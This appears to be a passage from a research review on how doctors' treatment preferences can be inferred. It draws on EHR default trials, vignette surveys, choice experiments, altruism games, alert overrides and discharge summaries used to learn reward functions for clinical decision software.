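The number of opioid tablets in a prescription should matter more to a doctor than the brand, because too few can leave a patient in pain and too many can lead to misuse. *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* (Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial with 490 prescribers and 21,331 patients at 32 primary care clinics and 4 emergency departments in New York. Half of the sites received a default of 10 tablets for new prescriptions. The others kept their existing settings, usually 30 tablets or a blank.

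| Prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites with the new default | 38.3% | 54.1% | +15.8 points |
| Sites without it | 28.4% | 36.0% | +7.6 points |

Doctors everywhere were prescribing fewer opioids, so without the second row, the default would appear to have twice its actual effect. After adjusting for differences between sites, prescribers and patients, the researchers estimated that the default had an effect of 7.6 points and reduced prescriptions by an average of 2.1 tablets. Even with the new default, 46% of prescriptions were for more than 10 tablets, so doctors often changed the number.

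In another trial, Juan Carlos Montoy and colleagues varied the default number of opioid tablets within two Californian emergency departments. The default had been 12 tablets in one and 20 in the other, according to Fernandez's *Opioid Prescriptions Affected by Computer Settings* (2020). Every four weeks, without telling the staff, they switched it at random to 5, 10, 15 or a blank that the doctor had to fill in. Over 4,320 prescriptions, each extra tablet in the default added 0.19 tablets to the prescription, according to HCPLive's *Altering EHR Settings Reduces Amount of Prescribed Opioids* (2020), or 0.08 after adjusting for other factors, so raising the default by ten tablets added only about one or two.

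Doctors may have real preferences about opioid quantities and be influenced by the default mainly when they are unsure. But a doctor who has typed "12" for years without thinking will also override a default of 5, so an override may reflect either a preference or a habit stronger than the default. Accepting a new default is evidence that the earlier choice meant little to the doctor.

Results from single hospitals vary a good deal. *Association between electronic medical record implementation of default opioid prescription quantities* found that a default of 10 tablets raised the share of 10-tablet prescriptions from 20.6% to 43.3% in two emergency departments where staff had been entering quantities by hand. *Implementing Electronic Health Record Default Settings to Reduce Opioid Overprescribing* describes a pilot of a 15-pill default. The share of prescriptions for exactly 15 pills rose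 from 15.9% to 37.2% in one health system, but only from 4.1% to 7.2% in a second, where the increase could be due to chance. Most of the six prescribers interviewed had not noticed the default and said they based their decisions on the patient's clinical characteristics.

A weak response can also mean that doctors already agree with the default. In *Effect of an Electronic Health Record "Nudge" on Opioid Prescribing*, a new default changed practice only where few prescriptions had followed national recommendations. The default also saved keystrokes, so doctors may have followed it partly to save effort, a motive unrelated to patients.

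### What a default can change besides effort

Doctors who follow a default don't necessarily have weak preferences, because a default can change their beliefs as well as make one option easier. Surgeons interviewed for *Surgeons’ Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions* took the default as a sign of what was expected and appropriate. One resident said, "We're very hardwired to believe Epic", referring to the company that makes the record system. A doctor like this may care a great deal about giving the right number of tablets and follow the default because she thinks an expert chose it. Her earlier choice may have reflected a firm preference combined with a different belief. This explanation is less likely for generics, which doctors already knew about, and for platelet counts, because orders fell back as soon as the default was removed.

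Overriding some defaults also takes more than a click. *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 562 patients with advanced cancer. For one group, the system ordered a palliative care consultation by default, and clinicians who opted out had to give a reason. In that group, 44% of patients had a consultation, compared with 8% under usual care. This gap is larger than in any of the opioid trials. But some oncologists may have accepted the order to avoid giving a reason, and others may have wanted the consultation already but not arranged it, so the result doesn't show that they were indifferent to palliative care.

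Gentler prompts sometimes have no effect. Six tools meant to encourage doctors to cut back unnecessary treatment, including diabetes drugs for older adults, improved adherence to a guideline by about 5 points in two pilot clinics. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* reports that the full randomised trial found no effect. The tools moved recommended options up a list and displayed reminders, but doctors still had to change a treatment the patient was already taking, which is the situation in which Feng found strong persistence.

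Defaults matter for the intensive-care databases too. *Nudging implementation of low tidal volume ventilation* describes a trial in 12 intensive-care units between 2021 and 2023. The ventilator order was prefilled with a small volume of air per breath, which protects the lungs. If a doctor accepts this default, the record contains the same number as if she had chosen it herself. A researcher who fits a reward function to such records needs to know which orders had defaults and when those defaults changed.

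### Rules of thumb

Habit leads doctors to repeat their last choice, but a bad outcome can lead them to switch. Manasvini Singh's *Heuristics in the delivery room* (2021) found that obstetricians were more likely to switch delivery methods for their next patient after a birth with complications. This happened after both vaginal and caesarean births, even though one patient's complications are almost no help in judging what the next patient needs.

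Suppose an obstetrician performs caesareans for 30% of comparable women, but for 35% when the previous patient had a complicated vaginal birth. If the model's state describes only the current patient, the extra operations look like noise or a slightly stronger general preference for surgery. If the researcher adds the previous birth to the state, the model fits better, but the inferred reward for operating is now 0.23 points higher after another woman's complication. More plausibly, a vivid memory has briefly distorted the obstetrician's judgment of risk.

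Treatment decisions can also change at round-number ages. Olenski and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral Heuristics in Coronary-Artery Bypass Graft Surgery*, found that heart-attack patients were less likely to have bypass surgery if they entered hospital just after their 80th birthday rather than just before it. Patients a couple of weeks apart in age are medically almost identical, so differences in health or prospects can't explain the drop. Doctors may think of one patient as "in his seventies" and the other as "in his eighties".

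If the rate of operating fell from 7% to 5% at the 80th birthday, a softmax model that allowed a step there would estimate a sudden drop of 0.36 points in the value of operating. A smoother model would spread the drop over several years, implying that doctors gradually value operating less as patients age. Neither result describes an aim that a doctor would recognise. Before calling the step a rule of thumb, though, the researcher should check whether a protocol set an age limit of 80, because the step would then reflect a constraint.

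Inverse reinforcement learning turns all of these patterns into rewards because it attributes choices to what the doctor values. Adding the last prescription, the default and the previous patient's outcome to the state lets the model predict more decisions, but it doesn't show which of the fitted rewards reflect the doctor's values. Someone building treatment software would have to manually remove the bonus for repeating a drug, or the software would learn to favor whatever it had prescribed last.

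## Surveys and choice experiments that ask clinicians directly

Records can't show whether a doctor would defend her usual choices, but a researcher can ask her. The intensivist who reviewed a learned reward judged only whether it looked like good medicine. With surveys, researchers can ask many doctors what they would do for the same patient, or have them make choices that measure their values. The most informative studies also include records of how the same doctors, or doctors in the same places, treat real patients.

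### The same patients for every doctor

Medicare spends nearly twice as much per person in some American regions as in others. In *Physician Beliefs and Patient Preferences* (2019), Cutler, Skinner and colleagues tried to explain this difference by sending written cases, called vignettes, to random samples of doctors. They received complete answers from 598 cardiologists and 967 primary care doctors.

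In one case, cardiologists considered a patient whose chest pain was under control, and primary care doctors considered a patient whose high blood pressure was under control. They wrote down how many months they would leave between routine visits. Guidelines at the time suggested 4 to 12 months for the chest pain and 3 to 6 for the blood pressure. In the regions the main analysis covered, 21% of cardiologists and 4.4% of primary care doctors would have seen the patient more often than the guidelines suggested.

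The other two cases were men with heart failure so severe that they had symptoms at rest. Up to half of such patients die within a year. The first man was 75, was already taking the maximum medication, and had not improved after doctors placed a stent. The second was 85 and came in short of breath, but felt better with more oxygen. Cutler and colleagues described both men as adequately insured, which removes one common constraint. Doctors rated how often they would arrange each of several treatments and how often they would discuss palliative care, which aims at comfort.

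| Cardiologists who would do this at least "most of the time" | 75-year-old | 85-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss palliative care | 29% | 44% |
| Recommend a pacemaker | 45% | 14% |
| Recommend an implanted defibrillator | 62% | Not asked |
| Admit to intensive care | Not asked | 18% |

Guidelines called for discussing palliative care with both men and advised against a defibrillator in heart failure this severe. Medicare does not pay for one in such cases.

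Cutler and colleagues called a cardiologist a "cowboy" if she would recommend at least one intensive treatment for each man most of the time, and a "comforter" if she would discuss palliative care with both most of the time. Primary care doctors saw only the 85-year-old's case, so their labels depend on that case alone. About a quarter of each group were cowboys, and 27% of cardiologists and 44% of primary care doctors were comforters.

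Of the cowboy cardiologists, 31% were also comforters, compared with 26% of the other cardiologists. A doctor can recommend a pacemaker and still talk to the patient about dying, perhaps because she wants the patient to choose. The two labels therefore aren't opposite ends of a single scale from prolonging life to providing comfort.

### From answers to Medicare spending

Cutler and colleagues were not allowed to match doctors' survey answers to the same doctors' insurance claims, so they compared regions. They had answers from an average of about six cardiologists and eight primary care doctors in each of 74 regions. They used these answers to predict Medicare spending in patients' last two years of life, adjusted for prices and for patients' age, sex and race.

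The shares of cowboys and comforters explained 36% of the variation in spending between regions. Adding how often doctors scheduled follow-up visits raised this to 62%, even though the survey covered few doctors per region. Spending was about 12% higher in regions with 15 percentage points more cowboys (one standard deviation), and 13% higher in regions with 12 points more doctors who scheduled visits too often (also one standard deviation).

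Patients' wishes seemed to matter less. In a separate survey, 73% of Medicare patients said they would have heart tests that their doctor thought unnecessary, and 8% said they would want a breathing machine to gain a little time at the end of life. Patients' answers alone explained 20% of the variation, but they added only about four percentage points once the model included the doctors' answers. This may understate patients' role, because their regional averages may be less accurate than the doctors'. The survey reached about 20 patients per region, a much smaller share of the region's patients than the share of its doctors who were surveyed.

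Cutler and colleagues then calculated that end-of-life spending in these regions would fall by 35%, and total Medicare spending by up to 12%, if there were no cowboys, every doctor were a comforter and everyone followed the guidelines on follow-up. They attribute this portion of spending to doctors' beliefs unsupported by clinical evidence.

The 35% is a projection from differences between regions. In the fullest version of the model, removing the cowboys lowers the logarithm of spending by about 0.16, correcting follow-up visits lowers it by 0.09, and turning every doctor into a comforter lowers it by 0.10. The comforter figure is less certain because it depends on an estimate whose 95% confidence interval includes zero.

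The link is weaker for heart attacks. Among 560,392 Medicare patients in 137 regions, spending over a year was about 15% higher where all the surveyed doctors were cowboys than where none were. A rise of 15 percentage points in the share of cowboys implies about 2% more spending. Currie and colleagues report 13% per standard deviation for heart-attack patients, but in the published paper effects of that size are for end-of-life spending.

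Cowboys' skill seems unlikely to explain the extra spending. If they did more because they were better at it, their patients should benefit, but heart-attack patients in regions with more cowboys were no more likely to survive the year. Only two of 17 measures of hospital quality were significantly related to the share of cowboys, and both were worse where there were more of them.

### Beliefs or values

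Doctors also answered questions about their pay, their practice and the pressures on them. These factors, along with age and other characteristics, explained only about 6% of the variation in who was a cowboy. Doctors in group practices were 10 percentage points less likely to be cowboys than those working alone or with one partner, which was the clearest pattern. Cutler and colleagues call the unexplained variation "beliefs".

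That part could equally reflect values or habit, and some of it is probably chance variation in how people fill in a five-point scale. Two cardiologists might both recommend the defibrillator, one because she thinks it will give the man two more good years, and the other because she thinks a dying patient should have every chance, even though she doubts it will help. Only the first is wrong about the evidence, but the survey had no question about the benefit they expected.

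The written cases that Djulbegovic and colleagues used did supply the benefits and harms, so differences between those answers are better evidence of values.

Doctors' answers may also reflect their circumstances. Cutler and colleagues assume that doctors answer as they practise, with pay, colleagues and shortages already taken into account. If so, a doctor's answer is no purer a measure of her values than her records. If she answers as she would in an exam, her answer may be closer to her medical opinion but a worse guide to what she does. Cutler and colleagues found that adding questions about money and organisation barely improved their predictions of spending. This fits their assumption, but it would also fit if those factors mattered little in either case.

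A doctor's survey answers may also change when she moves. The cardiologists Molitor studied adopted much of their new region's practice within a year of moving. If their survey answers would have changed as quickly, the share of cowboys reflects local custom as well as personal conviction.

Another objection, from the economist Louise Sheiner, is that doctors in unhealthy areas may picture a sicker patient than the one the survey describes. The survey would then predict spending because it measures local illness. Cutler and colleagues reply that doctors in the poorest regions were, if anything, less likely to recommend an early follow-up visit, although the difference was not significant. They also cite Finkelstein and colleagues' study of patients who moved. Moving doesn't suddenly change a patient's health, and the share of cowboy cardiologists helped explain how these patients' spending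 differed between regions.

### The same doctors with privately insured patients

If the survey measures something stable about doctors, it should help predict how they treat patients outside Medicare. Clemens, Léger and colleagues (2024), in *Physician Practice Preferences and Healthcare Expenditures*, matched the same survey to private insurance claims from a database of more than 50 million people. Among heart-attack patients, doctors' answers were much less strongly related to the intensity and cost of care than in Medicare. Differences in the prices that insurers pay seemed to explain part of the gap.

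Doctors' preferences could be identical in both settings and still have less effect where fees vary widely. In the softmax model with β = 1, suppose a cowboy values an intensive treatment one point more than her colleague does. If the fee leaves the colleague indifferent, he gives the treatment to 50% of patients and she gives it to 73%. If a generous insurer adds three points for both of them, he gives it to 95% and she gives it to 98%, so the gap shrinks from 23 percentage points to 3.

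Other explanations are possible, since privately insured patients are mostly younger and their heart attacks may leave less room for disagreement. Either way, the Medicare results don't describe American medicine as a whole. *Geographical Variation in Health Spending Across the US Among Privately Insured Individuals* reports that a region's Medicare spending is a poor guide to private insurers' spending there, and *Drivers of Variation in Health Care Spending Across US Counties* reports that Medicare pays for only 26% of personal health care.

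### Combining survey answers with prescriptions

In a choice experiment, a doctor repeatedly chooses between made-up drugs that differ in, for example, effectiveness, side effects and price. The researcher uses these choices to estimate how much weight the doctor gives each attribute. Economists call the result a stated preference, to distinguish it from the revealed preference in the doctor's actual prescriptions.

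Mark and Swait (2003), in *Using stated preference and revealed preference modeling to evaluate prescribing decisions*, estimated both for drugs that treat alcoholism. The two sets of weights can't be compared directly, because doctors may choose more consistently on a tidy questionnaire than in a clinic, and a higher β makes every weight look larger. A joint model therefore assumes that the weights *w* are the same in both settings and lets β differ:

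$$\pi_{\text{survey}}(a) \propto e^{\beta_S\, w \cdot x_a}, \qquad \pi_{\text{records}}(a) \propto e^{\beta_R\, w \cdot x_a}.$$

Here *x*<sub>a</sub> lists the attributes of drug *a*. The researcher sets β<sub>R</sub> to 1 and estimates β<sub>S</sub> along with the weights, choosing the values that make both sets of choices most probable. Suppose the separate estimates are as follows.

| Attribute | Survey | Records, first case | Records, second case |
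|---|---|---|---|
| Ten points more effective | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| More side effects | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Higher price | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

In the first case, every weight from the survey is twice the weight from the records. The doctors care about the same things in the same proportions, and their real prescriptions are just noisier. In the second case, no single multiplier converts one set of weights into the other, because price matters far more in practice than doctors said it did. Perhaps their patients can't afford the drug, or the doctors were reluctant to say that cost influenced them.

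Mark and Swait's joint estimation suggested that the stated and revealed weights were equal up to a scale factor. This is some of the best evidence that doctors' answers can match their decisions, though such a comparison can easily miss a real difference when the estimates are imprecise.

In most hospital data, a doctor who avoids an effective drug because she thinks it is useless will appear indifferent to effectiveness. Their study also dealt with this problem, by using doctors' opinions of each existing drug instead of clinical trial results to explain actual prescribing. But a doctor's opinion of a drug may also result from prescribing it. If she has prescribed it for years out of habit, she may rate it highly for that reason, and the model would count her habit as a preference for effective drugs.

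Surveys also let researchers study preferences that they can't infer from prescriptions. If every existing drug costs about the same, prescriptions don't show how much price matters to doctors. If the most effective drug also has the worst side effects, it is hard to tell which of the two a doctor is responding to. In a survey, researchers can describe hypothetical drugs, varying each attribute separately and including attributes that no drug on the market has.

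### Choices with real money

Doctors might say they put patients first because everybody expects them to. Some economists therefore measure selflessness by giving people money and letting them share it. In *Social preferences of future physicians*, Li, Dow and Kariv (2017) had 503 students at nine American medical schools divide tokens, worth 25 cents each, between themselves and an anonymous stranger. Each student made 50 decisions, and the researchers picked one at random to pay out.

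The exchange rate between tokens kept and tokens given changed from one decision to the next, which is necessary for telling selfishness apart from a wish to avoid waste. The table shows what three people would do under two exchange rates, with the student's own tokens first.

| Person | One token given up becomes two for the stranger | Two tokens given up become one for the stranger |
|---|---|---|
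| Cares only about herself | 50 and 0 | 100 and 0 |
| Cares equally about both, wants equal shares | 33 and 33 | 33 and 33 |
| Cares equally about both, wants the largest total | 0 and 100 | 100 and 0 |

Under the second exchange rate, someone who wants the largest total keeps everything, exactly as a selfish person would. Only the first exchange rate shows the difference. Li and colleagues fitted each student's choices with the formula

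$$U = \left[\alpha\, s^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)\, o^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho},$$

where *s* is the student's own payoff and *o* is the stranger's. The weight α is 1 for a purely selfish person and 0.5 for someone who counts both people equally. The parameter ρ is close to 1 for someone who cares about the total, and strongly negative for someone who cares about equal shares.

The students were more selfish than other Americans of similar age, by about 0.05 on the α scale, and cared more about the total. Students who planned to enter specialties that pay over $300,000 a year were more selfish than those who planned to enter lower-paid ones. This link with career plans suggests that the game measures something real, but the researchers warn that they had not compared its results with how anyone practises medicine.

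Li, Casalino and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental evidence of physician social preferences*, ran an equivalent game with 284 practising primary care doctors and cardiologists. The doctors were twice as likely to be altruistic as any comparison group, including the medical students. High incomes are unlikely to be the whole reason, because one of those groups was made up of well-paid Americans with graduate degrees. Working as a doctor may make people less selfish, or the doctors who volunteered may be unusual, since only about half of the medical groups the researchers contacted took part. Either way, medical students are a poor substitute for doctors in such experiments.

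Casalino, Kariv and colleagues (2024), in *Physician Altruism and Spending, Hospital Admissions, and Emergency Department Visits*, then linked 250 of these doctors to their patients' Medicare claims, which Cutler and colleagues couldn't do. They classified 45 doctors as altruistic because their choices clearly put more weight on the stranger's payoff than on their own. After adjustment for differences between doctors, practices and patients, the altruistic doctors' patients had 9% lower spending and 40% lower odds of a potentially preventable hospital admission.

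These results are tentative. Before adjustment, the altruistic doctors' patients cost more than the other doctors' patients, at $9,514 a year compared with $8,903. Only 34 of the altruistic doctors' 1,599 patients had a preventable admission, so a few more or fewer would noticeably change the estimate. When the researchers used a looser definition that classified 85 doctors as altruistic, none of the differences was statistically significant, and the one for emergency visits disappeared. The differences were also not significant when the researchers treated altruism as a continuous scale, although the estimates hardly changed.

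A game about money may also be a poor measure of concern for patients, since someone who shares few tokens with a stranger might still put a patient first. In *Which patients do I treat?*, Ahlert, Felder and Vogt (2012) gave future doctors and economists the same allocation problem in either medical or neutral terms. The economists chose more selfishly when the wording was neutral, according to *Looking inside the lab*, a review of such experiments. In *Exploring physician agency under demand‐side cost sharing*, medical students considered both patients' health and patients' finances when choosing treatments, even when they could easily profit from overtreatment.

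### Risk and delay

Researchers can avoid this problem by asking about health directly. *Doctor–patient differences in risk and time preferences* (Galizzi, Miraldo and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey of 300 patients and 67 doctors at a hospital in Athens. Patients there saw whichever doctor was free, so they had not picked doctors who thought like them.

To measure attitudes to risk, the survey offered a choice between two imaginary treatments. The safer one gave either 200 or 160 days of full health, and the riskier one gave either 385 or 10. The chance of the better result rose from 10% to 90% over nine questions for both treatments. At 40%, the safer treatment gives 176 days on average and the riskier one 160. At 50%, the averages are 180 and 197.5, so someone who cares only about the average switches to the riskier treatment at 50%. Someone who switches later is risk-averse.

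Doctors and patients were both mildly averse to risk in the health questions, with no systematic difference between them. On questions about money, the doctors were averse to risk and the patients were neutral. A researcher who used money gambles to predict treatment choices would therefore expect a difference between doctors and patients that didn't appear in the health questions.

The two groups did differ over delay. The survey asked people to choose between, for example, 360 days of full health starting in three months and a smaller number starting today. Doctors were more willing to wait. Suppose a doctor would need at least 300 days starting today to give up the delayed 360, while her patient would need only 200. If both were offered 240 days starting today, the patient would take them and the doctor would wait. If she decides by her own preferences, he will get a treatment he wouldn't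 have chosen, and nobody will be able to tell from the record.

Answers like these could supply the discount factor that researchers otherwise have to assume when they fit a reward function. But the survey asked doctors about their own health, and a doctor may discount future health differently when deciding for someone else. Also, the hospital's patients answered during the Greek economic crisis, when many people had reason to doubt promises about the future.

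### When doctors act against their own judgment

Some doctors say their decisions don't always follow their medical judgment. Cutler and colleagues asked doctors how often in the past year they had intervened for nonclinical reasons.

| Reason for intervening at least "sometimes" | Share of doctors |
|---|---|
| The patient expected it | 54% |
| To protect against a malpractice suit | 39% |
| Colleagues would have done it | 38% |
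| The referring doctor expected it (cardiologists only) | 31% |
| The practice's finances | 9% |

The survey doesn't measure how many procedures this involves, because a doctor who did it twice and one who does it every week could both answer "sometimes". Doctors who reported these pressures were not significantly more or less likely than the others to be cowboys.

The bottom row is hard to accept at face value because treatment changes when fees do. Records from before and after a fee change are better evidence of this motive than what doctors say, since doctors may be unaware of the influence or unwilling to admit it.

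A wish to look good is a less convincing explanation for the defibrillator answers. Cardiologists trying to impress the researchers would presumably have given the answer in the guidelines, but 62% gave the opposite one. Some might not have known the guidelines, though, and might have thought that doing more would look better. Imaginary patients also take none of the doctor's time and can't be harmed. But Cutler and colleagues cite earlier research in which doctors' answers to written cases predicted what they, or doctors in their area, went on to do.

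When a doctor's survey answers match her records, she probably endorses what she does and isn't acting mainly because of a full ward or a software default. Agreement doesn't show whether she acts from a belief or a value. It also doesn't show that she is right, because a doctor who recommends a defibrillator in a survey and later implants one may be making the same mistake both times.

A mismatch between survey answers and observed decisions is more useful if the researcher can check the possible reasons for it. Take the two doctors who each admitted 57% of their patients to intensive care, only one of whom was short of beds. Suppose both say in a survey that they would admit 95% of such patients. The first doctor's answer is accurate, and the shortage of beds explains the difference. The second doctor had beds to spare, so either the survey described a different kind of patient or she doesn't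 do what she says she would.

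## Overrides and clinical notes as evidence of preference

Survey answers and treatment records don't show what a doctor was thinking at the time, so a researcher who finds that they disagree has to guess why. Software overrides and discharge summaries come closer to showing it. An override records both what the doctor did and a recommended option she turned down, and a discharge summary contains her own description of the patient's care. Researchers have proposed learning reward functions from both kinds of data.

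### Learning from comparisons

Overrides and summaries can both supply comparisons, in which one treatment or course of care beats another. The usual model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives each course of care τ a total reward *R*(τ). The probability of preferring one course to another is a logistic function of the difference:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-[R(\tau_1)-R(\tau_2)]}}.$$

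If one course is worth 5 points and another 3, clinicians should prefer the better one 88% of the time. If they prefer it only 62% of the time, the researcher infers a difference of about 0.5 points.

This is the softmax rule with two options and β = 1. Its advantage is that comparison data include the alternative, whereas with an ordinary treatment record, the researcher has to assume what else the doctor considered.

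A comparison can also leave out treatment. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (Giordani, Even and colleagues, 2026) proposes showing clinicians two possible outcomes for a patient with Parkinson's disease, without saying which drug produced either. One outcome might be less tremor but worse memory. Because the question doesn't mention a drug, a clinician's overestimate of a drug can't affect her answer. Separate patient data then show how often each drug leads to each outcome.

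Clinicians have little time for such questions, so the method picks the comparisons that would be most informative about which drug is better. It was tested on a computer program that stood in for a clinician and had known preferences. When the difference between two drugs was moderate, the method had an average squared error of 0.0024 after 80 comparisons, against 0.0106 for comparisons picked at random. Real clinicians may find it much harder than the program did to compare outcomes that each have 13 parts.

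### When a clinician overrides the software

*Learning from Disagreement*, from April 2026, applies the comparison model to overrides. If the software recommends *r* and the clinician does *a*′ instead, the model gives that preference the probability

$$P(a' \succ r \mid s,c,\kappa) = \sigma\big(\beta(\kappa)\,[R(s,a',c) - R(s,r,c)]\big), \qquad \beta(\kappa)=\beta_0+\beta_1\kappa.$$

Here σ is the logistic function, *s* is the patient's state, *c* is the payment contract, and κ is the clinician's competence in that area of medicine, from 0 to 1. A more competent clinician has a larger β, so her choices have more influence on the learned reward.

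The contract matters because a practice paid per visit loses nothing by referring a patient with heart failure to a cardiologist, while one that earns more when patients reach a health target has a reason to start treatment itself. The paper concedes that clinicians rarely treat two similar patients differently because of their insurance. Contracts affect care more slowly, by influencing whether a practice hires pharmacists, sets up monitoring and expects its staff to learn to start the drugs. Payment therefore changes competence too, and separating their effects would require data from several organisations.

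To show why competence matters, the paper describes two clinicians who each reject an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that reduces hospital admissions for heart failure. A nurse practitioner two years out of training rejects it because he has never started a patient on one. An experienced internist rejects it because the patient's potassium is 5.6, which is above the normal range. A simple log would record the two overrides identically, but only the internist has judged that the drug is wrong for the patient. Even her override depends partly on a belief about what the drug does at that potassium level.

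Software that treated all overrides alike could drop a good recommendation, an error the paper calls suppression bias. If 35 of 50 clinicians reject a recommended drug because they lack experience with it, while the 15 who know it well accept it, a simple count goes against the drug by 35 to 15. If each experienced clinician counts three times as much, the drug wins by 45 to 35, but if each counts only twice as much, it still loses by 35 to 30. The overrides alone don't show which weight is right.

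The paper sorts overrides into five kinds, each with a different lesson for the software.

| Source of the override | Example | What needs to change |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The patient says she isn't taking her tablets | The software's description of the patient |
| Clinical judgment | The potassium is 5.6 | The reward function |
| Workflow | There is no time to counsel the patient today | Nothing |
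| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The software's description of the clinic |
| Capability | The clinician has never started the drug | The support the clinician gets |

Clinicians don't label their overrides this way, so the software would have to guess the kind of each override from what the clinician did instead, the clinician's past overrides, and what colleagues do. The list also leaves out overrides made from habit.

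*Learning from Disagreement* offers a framework and no data. The idea came from work in a functioning clinical service, but the paper's numbers are illustrative and tests of its predictions are still under way.

### Measuring competence without assuming the answer

The framework estimates a clinician's competence from how well the current reward function predicts her choices. It then uses these estimates to revise the reward function, which is circular. If most doctors using the software prescribe antibiotics too readily, the reward function will learn to favour antibiotics. A more careful doctor will then get a low competence estimate, and her overrides will count for less in the next round.

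The paper acknowledges this danger and proposes checking the finished reward function against patients' outcomes. If the treatments it scores highly are associated with worse outcomes, the developers should reject it and start again. But that check could mislead if patients whose doctors override the software are sicker to begin with.

A hospital could instead measure competence separately, before looking at any overrides. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), five sepsis experts scored every possible treatment for six difficult written cases before the study recruited anyone. The 228 critical care physicians who took part chose a treatment that the panel considered optimal in 47.1% of the decisions they made without software advice. A hospital could use scores on such a test as κ, and they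 would not depend on the reward function. They would still depend on the panel's values, so a physician who worried more than the panel about fluid in the lungs would lose marks for it, even if she understood every case perfectly.

The hospital could avoid this problem by asking clinicians how likely a patient's potassium is to be above 5.5 two weeks after starting the drug, and comparing many such answers with the blood tests. A clinician can predict this well regardless of what she thinks about the trade-off. This would measure her judgment of risk, but not her ability to carry out the treatment, which was the nurse practitioner's worry.

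### What a dismissed alert records

Most real overrides involve much less thought than the internist's. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (Wang, Goh and colleagues, 2022) examined 66,049 alerts at a hospital campus in Singapore. The alert warned doctors that a patient had had a urinary catheter for a long time and asked them to remove it or give a reason for keeping it. Doctors dismissed 91.2% of the alerts without doing either. They dismissed 72.5% of all alerts in under three seconds, which is hardly enough time to read the message and think about the patient. The average response took 5.9 seconds the first time a doctor saw the alert and 2.4 seconds the sixtieth time.

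Wang and colleagues gave each doctor a habit score that starts at 0. The score moves a fixed fraction of the way towards 1 each time the doctor dismisses an alert, and moves back towards 0 after any other response. If the fraction is a tenth, ten dismissals in a row raise the score from 0 to 0.65. Doctors with higher scores were more likely to dismiss the next alert, even after the researchers allowed for stable differences between doctors.

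Habit probably explains much of this, but the alert also returned every time a doctor opened the record, until someone answered it. On average, a doctor saw it about eight times for the same patient. A doctor who decided on Monday that her patient needed the catheter might dismiss the alert all week. Software that learned from overrides would count each dismissal as a separate rejection, although she had made only one decision.

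Many doctors don't give a real reason when asked why they overrode an alert, so asking helps less than it should. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that doctors and other staff at two Saudi hospitals gave no reason for 37.7% of overrides. For another 43.3%, they chose "physician approved override", which explains nothing. They typed their own explanation in less than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those entries were meaningless strings such as "Gjgfh".

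Some reasons for overriding an alert are informative but don't express disagreement with it. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode 59.6% of alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In nearly nine out of ten overrides, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. A comparison model would treat these delays as a preference against the recommended treatment.

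An override also reveals little about a doctor's preferences if the recommendation was poor. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, which sampled drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, reviewers judged only 28 of 382 alerts clinically relevant. Doctors with very different values would all reject an irrelevant warning, so here too the most informative decisions are those that could reasonably go either way.

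### Preferences from discharge summaries

A discharge summary has room for reasons that don't fit in an alert box. Tan and colleagues used the discharge summaries in MIMIC-IV to compare courses of sepsis care. GPT-OSS-120B, a language model, read each summary and scored the patient's course from 1 to 5. A score of 1 meant a sudden or early death, 2 a death after a long or expected decline, 3 survival with severe lasting harm, 4 a partial recovery and 5 a good recovery. The researchers treated higher-scoring courses as preferable, without any clinician comparing the patients. The model also rated how much each summary revealed about sepsis treatment, so that uninformative ones counted for less.

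Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries under the same scheme. The model gave exactly the same score as a clinician 72% of the time, and two clinicians agreed with each other 74% of the time. The model therefore applied the scheme about as well as a clinician would. This comparison does not test whether the scheme describes what the treating doctors wanted.

Tan and colleagues used the learned reward to train a treatment policy, and trained other policies on more familiar rewards. They then checked whether patients did worse when their doctors departed further from each policy. The table shows the change in patient outcomes associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in disagreement, after adjusting for age, severity and several other factors.

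| Source of the policy's reward | Days alive without organ support, first week | Hours until shock ended | Log-odds of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | −0.84 | +7.8 | +0.48 |
| Survival only | −0.62 | +5.1 | +0.50 |
| Organ failure, lactate and survival | −0.64 | +5.4 | +0.50 |

The policy based on summaries was about as closely associated with survival as the others were, and more closely associated with recovery. The same pattern appeared, usually more weakly, in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam. But these associations could arise even if the policy were no better. It favours light treatment for patients who look mildly ill in the data, and doctors who treat such patients more heavily may have noticed something worrying that the data omit.

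The reward is also weak evidence of what doctors were aiming at. Survival alone determines whether a patient can score above 2, and the finer distinctions come largely from the researchers' instructions. For example, they told the model that a new, lasting need for dialysis strongly favours a score of 3, but that discharge to a care facility alone does not. These judgments are reasonable, but they came from the researchers rather than the treating doctors.

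The comparisons are also between different patients. Anyone would prefer the course of a patient who recovered from a mild infection to that of one who died of sepsis with advanced cancer, but this doesn't show whether either should have had more fluid. The score also doesn't separate sepsis treatment from other care. In the paper's example, a man with low blood pressure briefly needed a vasopressor, received two stents and went home, and his course was given a score of 4. The reward model has to predict that score from his condition and his doses of fluid and vasopressor over at most 72 hours, although the stents may have mattered more.

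Doctors write discharge summaries after they know how the patient did. If a doctor holds back fluid and the patient recovers, she may credit careful fluid management in her summary. If the patient dies, she may describe the same decision as part of an irreversible decline, or leave it out. The example summary records that the vasopressor was stopped quickly, but not why the doctors chose it over more fluid. A note written that night, such as "holding fluids, worried about lungs," would be much better evidence of a reason, because its author couldn't yet know the result. Tan and colleagues suggest using notes from throughout the stay in future work.

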